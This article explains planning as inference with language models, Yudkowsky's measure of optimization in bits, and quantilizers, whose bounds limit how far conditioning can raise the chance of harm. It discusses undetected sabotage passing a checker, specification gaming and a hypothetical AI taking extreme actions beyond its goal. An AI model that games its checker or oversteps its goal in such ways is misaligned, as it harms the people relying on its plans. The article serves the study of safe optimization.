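# Conditioning on improbable outcomes as a measure and limit of optimization

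## Planning by conditioning a predictive model

Planning as inference is a way of choosing actions with a predictive model. A planner assumes that a desired outcome has occurred, then uses probability to infer which actions most likely led to it. The idea has roots in the artificial intelligence research of the 1980s, and it also applies to large language models, which are predictive models of text. One drawback is that ambitious outcomes are those to which the model assigned a low probability, so a planner with a more ambitious goal has to assume a less probable event.

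### What a predictive model provides

A predictive model over sequences assigns a probability to every sequence of a certain kind, such as strings of text, series of moves or runs of camera images. Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They compute the probability of a text by multiplying the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) stresses that this left-to-right product is only one way to split up the probability of a text. The choice of direction matters a good deal for planning.

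Training on a large body of text fits these step-by-step probabilities. The resulting model, before any training toward a goal, is called the base model, and the probabilities it assigns to plans and outcomes are called the prior.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue that a large language model can be understood as a predictive model of the world as seen through a "camera", the text that reached its training data. They list other views, such as that the model is a loose collection of heuristics, but base their reasoning on the predictive one. On this view, a prompt conditions the model. Conditioning means keeping only the possibilities in which a stated event occurs and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one, which gives a distribution called the posterior. Conditioning on a later event can also change the probabilities of earlier ones. In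 an example from Hubinger and colleagues, the discovery of buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow strongly implies that the treasure was already there yesterday. Similarly, conditioning on a success that somebody wants makes it possible to infer the earlier steps that would probably have led to it, and those steps form a plan.

### From prediction to a plan

*Planning as inference*, a short 2012 cognitive science article by Botvinick and Toussaint, describes two ways to plan with a model of how actions, outcomes and rewards go together. The planner can sample possible futures from the model, as in a tree search, or it can assume that its actions will bring reward and look for the actions that make this assumption most plausible. *Planning as Inference in Probabilistic Models*, a survey of work from 2006 to 2026, credits the modern form of the second method to 2006 work by Toussaint and Storkey.

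Write x for a plan and E for the event of success. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each plan on the assumption of success:

P(x | E) = P(E | x) × P(x) / P(E)

Here P(x) is the prior probability of plan x, P(E | x) is the chance that the plan succeeds, and P(E) is the overall chance of success, which is the sum of P(E | x) × P(x) over all plans.

Suppose a traveler has to reach an airport by noon and has four ways to get there. The second column shows a predictive model's prior for each, based on the traveler's habits.

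| Plan | Prior | Chance of arriving by noon | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 60% | 5% | 3% | 15% |
| Train | 25% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| Taxi | 10% | 80% | 8% | 40% |
| Neighbor's car | 5% | 80% | 4% | 20% |

The products add up to 20%, which is P(E), and dividing each product by P(E) gives the posterior. The bus drops from the most probable plan to the least probable. The taxi and the neighbor's car are equally likely to succeed, so they keep the two-to-one ratio they had in the prior, as any two equally effective plans would.

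The posterior describes travelers who arrived by noon, including those who took the bus and got lucky. A traveler who samples a plan from this distribution still faces the ordinary odds on the trip itself, and arrives by noon only about 54% of the time.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives what has become the standard account of the method for plans with many steps. Levine attaches to each step a yes-or-no "optimality variable", which is true with a probability equal to the exponential of that step's reward. (Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability.) Conditioning on all of these variables being true multiplies the probability of each possible course of events by the exponential of its total reward. The result is a tilted distribution, a graded form of conditioning with no sharp line between success and failure. When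 every action has a fixed result and the prior over actions is uniform, the most probable course of events is the one with the highest reward. When results depend on chance, conditioning on success also makes lucky results more probable, so the planner becomes over-optimistic and favors gambles with a small chance of a large reward. Levine avoids this by letting inference change only the choice of actions, while holding the probabilities of their results fixed. In neuroscience, *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* also conditions on optimality variables.

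A second problem arises even without luck in the world's responses. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) describes a mountain race with two forks. A runner who takes the ridge reaches a fork where one path leads to certain success and the other into a chasm. A runner who takes the forest succeeds three times in four, whichever path they take at the second fork. If the prior gives even odds at every fork, the ridge has a 1/2 chance of success and the forest 3/4, so conditioning on success sends the runner over the ridge with probability 0.4 and through the forest with probability 0.6. But a runner who conditions on success again at the second fork will never choose the chasm, so taking the ridge would guarantee success. Conditioning at the first fork misses this because it assumes that later choices follow the prior. A runner who conditions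 at both forks succeeds 85% of the time, compared with 62.5% under the prior and 100% with the best choices.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) finds a "clear and simple shortcoming" in Levine's framing. In Karwowski and Douglas's summary, the posterior does not reflect how much the planner still has to learn about its actions. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* distinguishes perception, which conditions on observations already made, from planning, which conditions on desired observations. A planner that picks a goal by desirability alone and then conditions on it ignores whether the goal is reachable. This is easy to overlook because Bayes' rule rescales the posterior to sum to one, whether P(E) was one in five or one in a billion.

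Even so, the method has been useful with current models. *Bayesian Language Decision* (2026), from the University of Texas at Austin, treats each choice of action as Bayesian inference, with recent history as the prior and a planner's target as the evidence. It queries one model in three contexts and combines the outputs, with no further training. Across three models and four interactive benchmarks, the average success rate rose from 14.76% to 40.38%.

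### Beginnings are cheap and endings are not

If the plan is itself a text and a language model supplies the prior, conditioning on the text's opening takes almost no extra computation. The model is trained to continue texts from their openings, so the probability it assigns to a text is already a product of next-token probabilities, each conditioned on everything before that token. Sampling tokens one at a time after a given opening therefore produces an exact draw from the posterior given that opening. This design is also restrictive because the prompt must always be the prefix, as *Reviving Any-Subset Autoregressive Models with Principled Parallel Sampling and Speculative Decoding* (2025) notes of models built this way.

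Planning needs P(beginning | ending), which the model doesn't give directly. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain et al., 2023) illustrates the problem with a three-sentence story. A cat is hungry in the first sentence and sleepy in the last, and the task is to sample the missing middle sentence, in which she perhaps eats a mouse. The model can easily score any proposed middle by multiplying the token probabilities of the three sentences joined together. But to sample middles with the right frequencies, one must divide that score by the total score of all possible middles, and there are far too many to add up.

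Even very simple endings cause the same problem. In *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024) consider the condition that a sentence ends with the word "dog". Exact conditioning would require listing every such sentence, which is about 2 × 10^42 sentences for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of ten tokens. The usual shortcut is to block, at each step, any token that would make the condition impossible to meet. This guarantees the ending but samples from the wrong distribution, because the sentences it produces are likely step by step but may be unlikely as wholes. The problem remains for newer models that fill in many tokens in parallel. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), which studies such models, calls inference over general constraints intractable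 and covers only constraints that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check.

One formula, set out in *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance*, shows exactly what is missing. To draw from the posterior one token at a time, a sampler would use

P(next token | text so far, E) = P(next token | text so far) × P(E | text with that token) / P(E | text so far)

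The base model supplies the first factor on the right. The second factor is the chance of eventual success after the token divided by the chance before it, and a model trained only to continue text does not output this ratio.

Opening a prompt with "The following plan worked" puts the outcome before the plan, but it conditions the model only on the appearance of those words. Advertisements, novels and mistaken memoirs can open the same way. Hubinger and colleagues make the general point that one can condition such a model only on observations, never on the facts behind them. Other systems train on sequences of actions labeled with their reward, and are then given a high reward as the label. Karwowski and Douglas report that these systems fail systematically where results depend on luck.

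A more thorough fix is to train a second model that reads from right to left. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *LEDOM*, training models of 2 and 7 billion parameters on 435 billion tokens of text. Given a closing sentence in which a man leaves his job to start a business, their model writes the life story that comes before it. Both directions describe the same distribution, so in theory the reversal should lose nothing, but Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, found that models predict the next token slightly but very consistently better than the previous one. The gap in ability is wider for LEDOM, whose 7-billion-parameter version solved 1.22% of a set of programming problems, against 13.41% for a forward model with the same design and data. A reverse model also needs the ending as literal text, so it is little help when the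 desired outcome is that a bridge stands and the plan is an engineering drawing.

*BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) studies a small version of the problem, recovering a question from its answer, and shows what the prior contributes. Searching only for the prompt that makes the answer most probable finds gibberish strings that elicit the answer more reliably than the real question does. The Bayesian version weighs both the probability of the answer and the prior probability of the question. Sampling from that posterior required a separate procedure, which started from a reverse model's guess and revised it a token or two at a time. On 371 question-answer pairs, this procedure gave the most fluent questions of any method tested, with a modest loss in how strongly they elicited the answer.

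### Sampling, selecting and training

The simplest way to condition on an outcome is rejection sampling, which draws samples from the prior and discards those in which the outcome doesn't occur. The remaining samples are exact draws from the posterior. The method needs only a checker, such as a test, a person or a reward model (a model trained to score outputs), to decide whether each sample achieved the outcome. In the airport trip example, one sample in five is kept.

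Best-of-N draws N samples from the base model and keeps the one that scores highest. Unlike rejection sampling, it always returns a sample, even when all N are bad. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) evaluates a trained model by how close a single sample from it comes to the best of many samples from another model.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy if we treat the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Both selection and training turn the base model's policy into a new one.

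KL divergence measures the difference between the two. It is the average of the logarithm of the new probability over the prior probability, taken over draws from the new distribution:

KL(new ‖ prior) = Σ new(x) × log₂ [ new(x) / prior(x) ]

In the airport case, the bus becomes four times less probable, the train stays the same, and the two cars become four times more probable. The base-2 logarithms of these changes are −2, 0, 2 and 2, and their average under the posterior, which is the KL divergence, is 0.9 bits. When the KL divergence is large, the new policy often produces things that the base model rarely would. Many papers, including *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025), use natural logarithms, and dividing their figures by 0.693 converts them to bits.

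Amortization means doing the search once, during training, so that the model can then give good answers in a single draw. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020) classifies methods of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, by whether they repeat the inference or amortize it. In a small demonstration, Hu and colleagues asked a language model for random whole numbers up to 100, and it strongly favored some over others. Ordinary reward-based training taught it to give valid numbers but left the bias in place. Training it to match a uniform distribution cut its KL divergence from that distribution by a factor of more than 30,000.

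In theory, selection and training can produce the same distribution. A softened best-of-N picks one of N samples at random, strongly favoring those with high scores. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (2025) shows that an ideal version of this method becomes equivalent to an ideal version of reinforcement learning from human feedback as N grows without limit.

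### The twenty-step plan

The example with four plans and a one-in-five chance of success is too easy to test these methods, so the rest of the discussion uses a harder one. A plan now has twenty choices, each between two options, and it succeeds only if all twenty are right. Under the prior, each choice has an even chance of being right, independently of the others. Only one of the 2^20 (1,048,576) possible plans works, so the prior chance of success is 2^-20, about one in a million. In the simplest version, the checker can judge only finished plans.

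Conditioning on success is easy to describe here, since the posterior puts all its probability on the one plan that works. At each step, a right choice doubles the chance of eventual success and a wrong one reduces it to zero, so the token-by-token formula gives the right option a corrected probability of 1/2 × 2 = 1. Anyone who knew these ratios could write out the plan in twenty steps. But knowing them requires already knowing which option is right at each step, and the base model's even odds don't identify it.

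The following sections cover what it takes to reach this outcome, what changes when a model does reach it, and whether the result is safe. If stronger planning means conditioning on a less probable outcome, reaching that outcome takes either search or training. Search means drawing from the base model about a million times and keeping the success, which is a plan that the base model could have produced anyway. Training means changing the model until it gives the right plan in a single draw. The prior is then no longer a reason to trust what the model does in situations that its training data rarely or never contained.

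## Improbability as a measure of optimization

Under the prior, the twenty-step plan succeeds about once in a million tries, while the airport trip succeeds one time in five. A planner that reliably succeeds at the twenty-step plan has therefore done much more optimization than one that reliably catches a flight, and bits of optimization measure the difference. The number of bits for an outcome equals the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior, so it measures how far a model's distribution has to shift from the prior to reach that outcome every time.

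### Counting in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed the measure. Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, wanted to quantify how strongly a mind, or any other process, steers events toward what it prefers. The calculation ranks the possible outcomes, adds up the prior probability of every outcome at least as good as the one that occurred, and takes the negative base-two logarithm:

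bits = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the one reached)

An outcome on the edge of the best half scores one bit, and one on the edge of the best quarter scores two. The logarithm lets the scores of independent outcomes be added together. It also keeps the numbers manageable when good outcomes are very rare. Yudkowsky points out, for example, that it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

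In the twenty-step plan, the checker ranks success above failure and makes no other distinction. Success has a prior probability of 2^-20 and nothing ranks above it, so it scores 20 bits, one for each choice. A failed plan scores zero, because every outcome is at least as good as failure.

A checker that counted right choices would give partial credit. Only 21 of the 1,048,576 plans have nineteen or more right choices, so a plan with a single mistake scores 15.6 bits, and fixing that mistake adds another 4.4. A plan with ten right choices scores only 0.8 bits. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, shows the same pattern with three coin flips, where three heads score three bits but two heads score only one.

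The ranking of outcomes has to be fixed before the outcome occurs. Otherwise, any string produced by thirty coin flips could count as 30 bits of optimization, because we could choose a ranking that puts that string at the top. Yudkowsky's answer is to credit a process with a goal only if naming the goal shortens the description of what happens. Conditioning avoids the problem because the planner specifies the event E at the start.

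### Why conditioning costs exactly that many bits

Let x stand for a complete course of events, including both the plan and its result, so that E either occurs in x or doesn't. Conditioning divides the probability of every x in E by P(E), so

P(x | E) / P(x) = 1 / P(E)

Every draw from the posterior lies in E, so this ratio is the same for all of them. Averaging its logarithm over those draws gives

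KL(posterior ‖ prior) = −log₂ P(E)

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet et al., 2024) uses this identity for text that must meet a strict requirement. Here P(E) is the acceptance rate, the share of the base model's samples that rejection sampling keeps.

For the airport trip, P(E) is one in five, which gives 2.3 bits. The KL divergence calculated earlier for the same trip was 0.9 bits, because it measured only the choice of plan. The other 1.4 bits come from assuming good luck on the road. In the twenty-step plan, where the choices determine the result, the two figures are equal.

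Many other distributions also make E certain. A planner could, for instance, always produce the same successful plan. Let Q be any distribution of this kind. For every x in E, the ratio of Q(x) to P(x) is the ratio of Q(x) to the posterior, multiplied by 1/P(E). Taking logarithms and averaging over Q gives

KL(Q ‖ prior) = KL(Q ‖ posterior) − log₂ P(E)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Of all the distributions that make E certain, the posterior is therefore the closest to the prior, and every other one is farther away by exactly its divergence from the posterior. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011), a paper on storing uncertain readings of scanned text, gives a short proof of the same result and uses it to justify leaving the relative probabilities of the stored readings unchanged.

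Suppose that two of the million or so plans worked instead of one. Conditioning on success would give each a probability of one half, and the resulting distribution would be 19 bits from the prior. A system that always produced the same working plan would be 20 bits from the prior. The extra bit would come from favoring one working plan over the other, which the goal doesn't require. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe a similar effect in training. A language model trained only to maximize reward should eventually put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They cite losses of fluency and variety in translation, summarization, story generation and code.

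### Partial conditioning

Most systems favor good outcomes without insisting on them. The usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, which is a constant β times the KL divergence from the base model (in nats, the natural-logarithm unit). Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible policy for this objective is the tilted distribution

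new(x) = prior(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward and Z rescales the probabilities to sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof, which resembles the one above. For any policy Q, the objective equals β ln Z − β × KL(Q ‖ tilted). Only the last term depends on Q, and it vanishes when Q is the tilted distribution. A large β keeps the policy near the prior. With a yes-or-no reward, shrinking β toward zero turns the tilted distribution into the posterior.

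If the reward is 1 for success on the twenty-step plan and 0 for failure, setting β to about 0.072 makes success and failure equally likely. Half the draws are then the right plan, which has become 2^19 times as probable, and the other half are failures, which have become half as probable. The KL divergence is the average of 19 and −1, or 9 bits, which is less than half the 20 bits needed to succeed every time.

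A planner can also condition on its result being in the best fraction q of what the prior would produce. That event has probability q, so conditioning on it amounts to log₂(1/q) bits of optimization. A quantilizer works this way, and the next section covers its safety bounds.

Best-of-N needs a slightly longer calculation. Replace each sample's score with its percentile among the base model's outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. If there are no ties and no single output carries much probability, the base model's percentiles spread evenly over the scale. The highest of N samples falls below a level u with probability u^N, so its density at u is N × u^(N−1), compared with 1 under the base model. The average of the logarithm of that ratio is

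ln N − (N−1)/N nats

For N = 1,024, this comes to 5.9 nats, or about 8.6 bits, compared with 10 bits for conditioning on the top 1/1,024. Best-of-N has the lower figure because it doesn't guarantee a result in the top 1/1,024. About 37% of the time, none of the 1,024 samples is in that range.

Many papers treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Drawing more samples can at most double the probability of the better output, so the KL divergence never exceeds one bit, while the formula grows without limit. They also showed that the formula is accurate when no output is likely to turn up twice among the N samples. If all rewards differ, their bound keeps the error for N =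 1,024 below 0.01 nats as long as no output has a probability above about one in 200 million, a condition that long texts usually meet.

The twenty-step plan with its yes-or-no checker is far from meeting it, since nearly all the samples tie:

| Method | Chance of success | KL from the prior (bits) | Best-of-N formula (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 0.0001% | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 1,024 | 0.1% | 0.008 | 8.6 |
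| Tilted distribution, β = 0.072 | 50% | 9.0 | – |
| Best of 1,048,576 | 63% | 11.7 | 18.6 |
| Conditioning on success | 100% | 20 | – |

The policy in the second row hardly moved, although the formula would give a large estimate of its movement. Almost always, all 1,024 samples fail and the system returns an ordinary failure.

With a yes-or-no checker, best-of-N matches the tilted distribution for some β. When rewards take more than two values, the match is usually approximate. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) assume that no two outputs tie and compare the methods at the KL divergence that the formula gives. For single-token outputs, they find an exact match only if the chance of a reward below a given level grows exponentially with that level, up to some maximum. For long outputs, they prove that the difference per token shrinks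 to zero if each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, the reward is a sum of local parts, and N grows exponentially with length. If N grows at a tenth of a bit per token, a 200-token text needs about a million samples. Their theorem allows the total difference to keep growing, but more slowly than the length of the text.

### What the number leaves out

The score depends on the prior. If a better base model got each of the twenty choices right 99% of the time, success would have a prior probability of 82%, and the same plan would score 0.3 bits instead of 20. Yudkowsky accepted this consequence. People give a high probability to solutions they find without effort, so an "obvious" solution scores close to zero bits under their prior, even if a chimpanzee would never find it. He thought this partly explained why so many people saw no progress in AI, since the machines of the time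 did worse than the obvious solution.

In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post that compares several measures, one reader objects that under this definition nothing would count as an optimizer to someone who knew everything. Another replies that the prior should describe what to expect if no optimizer were present, so knowing about the optimizer doesn't change it. But such a default can be hard to construct. A taco is much easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, for example, and a further commenter argues that working out such defaults is nearly the whole problem. Language models make this easier because the base model supplies an explicit default, but bits counted against one base model aren't comparable with bits counted against another.

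The measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. In Yudkowsky's example, a single switch decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. If the two settings were equally likely beforehand, setting the switch correctly scores one bit, the same as correctly calling a coin toss. A planner that maximizes its average score can therefore choose an option that is worth less on average. Suppose a default process pays $0, $90 or $100 with equal probability. A guaranteed $90 scores 0.58 bits, while a coin flip between $0 and $100 averages 0.79 bits, so the planner would take the coin flip even though it pays only $50 on average.

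Luck also raises the score. A traveler who takes the bus and happens to arrive by noon scores the same 2.3 bits as one who sensibly takes a taxi. Even a traveler who picks a plan at random from the prior averages 0.46 bits. Altair notes that a median outcome already scores one bit with no optimization, and prefers to measure the difference between a system's starting state and its later state. Another proposal, in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, is to average the score over all the outcomes the optimizer might have brought about. By that standard, always taking the taxi scores 1.9 bits, and drawing a plan from the posterior scores 1.2.

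Other commenters complained that the score doesn't account for effort. One compared two tasks, each requiring a string of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighboring bits may differ, so only all zeros and all ones qualify, and the score is 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must play as a pleasant song when read as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so the score is lower, yet the song is much harder to write. Yudkowsky replied that the first task really would be harder for a searcher that could only submit guesses and learn whether they passed. People find it easy because they immediately think of a short program that does it.

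A later comment distinguishes power from effort. Power is how improbable the results are, which an observer can see from outside. Effort depends on the search method and on how much work each attempt takes. A system that goes through a million drafts to find the twenty-step plan has the same power as a trained model that writes it in one go. The number of bits determines the effort only for blind sampling, where each extra bit doubles the expected number of draws. Yudkowsky makes a related point about the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did their optimization once, and that work was amortized over every game, while the machine had to optimize each game separately.

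An AI can also behave in extreme ways and still score low. One commenter imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip. It can score about one bit at most, even if it vaporizes the coin and builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of machinery around a star, to power a search for any sign that it was tricked. Under a prior over the AI's whole behavior, this would be extremely improbable. By the equation for Q above, a system that makes E certain departs from the prior by at least −log₂ P(E) bits, but it can depart by any larger amount.

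Yudkowsky wrote that highly optimized events are strong evidence of an optimizer. A commenter objected that this repeats a well-known mistake about p-values, which give the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If any optimizer in the situation would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. The right measure of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the actual outcome with an optimizer divided by its probability without one. The objection is correct, but it applies only to using the score to detect optimizers. A planner that conditions on an event it has chosen isn't trying to infer whether an optimizer exists, so −log₂ P(E) remains the right measure of how far it departs from the prior.

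### Rival measures

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a score that is still measured in bits but avoids some of these faults. Its simplest change is to score an action by the average number of bits over the outcomes it might produce. This prevents a single lucky result from determining the score, but the score still ignores how much better one outcome is than another, as the choice between $90 and the coin flip showed.

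Another proposal weights outcomes by utility, a number for how good each one is, measured relative to the worst possible outcome. The score is the negative logarithm of the share of the default's average utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. Changing the units or zero point of the utilities doesn't change the score, which is necessary because utilities have no natural units or zero. In the money example, $100 scores 0.93 bits, but $90 scores zero because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the average, so the whole average comes from outcomes at least as good as $90. The second-best of three outcomes always scores zero for the same reason, although the post introduced the formula partly to give more credit to a second-best outcome that is nearly as good as the best.

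The post itself rejects the formula for a different reason, its sensitivity to the worst outcome. Adding a terrible outcome with zero probability can change every score, although an event that can't occur shouldn't affect them. The post describes the scores as falling arbitrarily low, but in the money example they rise. If the list includes a loss of a million dollars with zero probability, $100 scores 1.58 bits and $90 scores 0.58, just as in Yudkowsky's original measure, because the gap between $90 and $100 is negligible compared with the loss.

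A third approach, from AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, assigns each outcome a probability proportional to two to the power of its utility, then designs a code that gives shorter descriptions to more probable outcomes. Maximizing average utility is then the same as minimizing the average description length. This takes full account of how much better one outcome is than another, but the number of bits depends on the units of utility. A guaranteed $90 beats the coin flip by 40 bits if utility is measured in dollars, but by 0.4 bits if it is measured in hundreds of dollars.

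Some of this difficulty is unavoidable, because a score that averages over outcomes and always ranks actions by expected utility must be expected utility on some scale. Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, proposed giving up the averaging over outcomes. Garrabrant's score is the smallest KL divergence between the default and any distribution with at least as much expected utility as the action being scored. The coin flip scores zero because the default's average of $63 already beats it. To compute the divergence, Garrabrant averages the log-ratio over the default distribution. If one averages over the new distribution instead, as in the KL divergence used here, the closest distribution that does well enough is a tilted one.

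### How much one observation can unlock

Wentworth also asked how many bits of optimization a planner can gain from one bit of observation. A simple kind of lock shows that there is no limit. The lock is a machine that carries out any twenty-step plan, but only if the user also enters the position of a hidden switch, which is equally likely to be up or down. If the user gets it wrong, the machine takes twenty random steps. Somebody who knows the right plan but not the switch position succeeds half the time, for an average of 10 bits. Looking at the switch raises the average to 20. With a thousand-step plan, the same look would add 500 bits.

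The observation is so valuable only because somebody built the machine to respond to it. Passwords work the same way. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagines a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He would then be able to steer the world more than Einstein could, without having become any more intelligent.

A limit reappears if we measure the chance of success instead of the average score. Looking at the switch only doubles that chance, from one half to one. A planner that can't observe a yes-or-no fact can guess it at random and act on the guess, and it will succeed at least half as often as a planner that observes it. One bit of observation can therefore at most double the chance of success, and k bits can multiply it by at most 2^k.

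Prompts are subject to a similar limit. If a model assigns a prompt the probability P(prompt), the chance of success after the prompt is at most P(E) / P(prompt), because success together with the prompt can't be more probable than success alone. A prompt that makes the twenty-step plan certain must therefore have a prior probability of 2^-20 or less. The correct plan, entered as the prompt, has a probability of exactly 2^-20.

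## The case that staying close to the prior limits harm

The limit on how much a prompt can raise the chance of success also applies to how much conditioning can raise the chance of a disaster. Conditioning on an event E multiplies the probability of any other event by at most 1/P(E), so disasters that are extremely rare under the prior stay rare after moderate conditioning. A planner that searches for the highest-scoring plan has no such limit, because it can settle on a plan that the prior would almost never produce. This is the main reason to think that conditioning is a safer kind of optimization.

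### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor turned this idea into a design in 2015 as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Taylor's paper, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", addresses systems whose goals leave out something their operators care about. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

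A quantilizer needs a base distribution over actions that its operators trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches a maximizer that can choose only among actions the base distribution might produce.

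Taylor's theorem concerns any cost c(a) that is never negative, including one that nobody thought to write into the utility function. The quantilizer's average cost is at most 1/q times the average cost of the base distribution. To prove this, note that the quantilizer drops every action outside the best fraction q and divides the probabilities of the rest by q. (An action that straddles the cutoff keeps only part of its probability.) For every action a, then,

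Q(a) ≤ P(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a) × c(a)

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% therefore causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as sampling from the base distribution would, and one that picks from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much. The proof assumes only that the amount of harm is never negative, so the bound covers harms that nobody foresaw.

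Taylor also proved that no other design does better under the same restriction. A system that has to keep every possible cost within 1/q times its base level can't give any action more than 1/q times its base probability, because all the cost might fall on that one action. A quantilizer gets the most utility under this cap because it raises the probability of the best action to the cap, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to one.

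Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that other ways of mixing imitation with optimization can lose the guarantee. For example, a system might choose the single action with the best weighted sum of utility and closeness to human behavior, which gives that action a probability of one. If the action's base probability was one in a trillion, the system has multiplied both that probability and the expected harm from the action by a trillion.

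The cap also helps with a worry about satisficers, which accept any plan above a minimum score. A satisficer might build a maximizer, because a maximizer would easily clear the minimum. The probability that a quantilizer builds one is at most 1/q times the probability under its base distribution. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that if a quantilizer does build a successor, it has no special reason to make that successor a quantilizer.

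### The same bound for conditioning

For conditioning, the proof takes one line. The event "bad and E" can't be more probable than "bad" alone, so

P(bad | E) = P(bad and E) / P(E) ≤ P(bad) / P(E)

Each bit of optimization doubles the right-hand side. If a disaster has a prior probability of one in a billion, the bound grows as follows:

| Bits of optimization | Upper bound on the chance of disaster |
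|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a billion |
| 10 | 1 in a million |
| 20 | 1 in a thousand |
| 25 | 3.4% |
| 29 | 54% |
| 30 | None (the formula gives 107%) |

Success on the twenty-step plan takes 20 bits. Suppose that about once in a billion tries, the base model writes the right plan but includes sabotage that the checker doesn't detect. Conditioning on success keeps these plans along with the ones without sabotage, so about one accepted plan in a thousand contains sabotage, which is as bad as the bound allows. With thirty steps, success would have a prior probability slightly below one in a billion, and the bound would allow every successful plan to contain sabotage.

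The actual risk is often lower than the bound. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on success raises the risk only if bad plans are more likely to succeed than plans in general. If a disaster is independent of whether the plan succeeds, conditioning leaves its probability unchanged.

The bound also holds when a planner draws a plan from the posterior and the outcome is then left to chance, because no plan becomes more than 1/P(E) times as probable as it was. In the airport example, this limit is five. Suppose the bus costs $3, the train $10 and the taxi $60, while the neighbor drives for free. Conditioning on arriving by noon doesn't take fares into account. It raises the average fare from $10.30 to $26.95, a factor of 2.6, which is well within the limit.

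A cap on every probability ratio is stricter than a cap on KL divergence. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when one rare disaster becomes far more likely.

### What the guarantee requires

*Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. A random pick is probably fine, but a search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one. The paper also asks where trusted distributions would come from. The theorem limits risk to a known multiple of the base distribution's risk, but that base risk is unknown. It is also hard to measure by testing, since 95% confidence that the rate of disasters is below one in a billion would require about three billion samples without a disaster. If the true rate were one in a million, the bound would stop guaranteeing anything at about 20 bits of optimization instead of 30.

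Hidden benefits can also weaken the guarantee. Carey treats a system's true performance as its visible score plus a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k under the base distribution. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus k/q. If the hidden part can be as high as c, this minimum falls by a further (1/q − 1) × c.

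Hidden benefits can mask hidden harms in the average. Suppose that half of ordinary actions do 1,000 units of unseen good and the other half do 1,000 units of unseen harm. The base distribution then looks harmless, with an average of zero, but the harmful half could be the half with the better visible scores. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues for assuming no limit when an AI is fully general and autonomous, because its actions could have complex effects far into the future.

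A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post by AI safety researcher Adam Jermyn, adds that each action's hidden harm must have an upper limit. The theorem requires only that the average harm under the base distribution be finite, but an action with a probability of one in a trillion and 10^15 units of harm adds 1,000 units to that average, which could make the guarantee useless. Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. Bounding only the probability of a disaster avoids this problem but ignores how bad the disaster is.

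Repeated use adds to the risk. If each use carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, a thousand independent uses carry about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Repetition within a single plan can be worse. A system that quantilizes each step of a twenty-step plan with q = 1/2 at most doubles the probability of any single choice, but it can make a whole plan 2^20 times as probable. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

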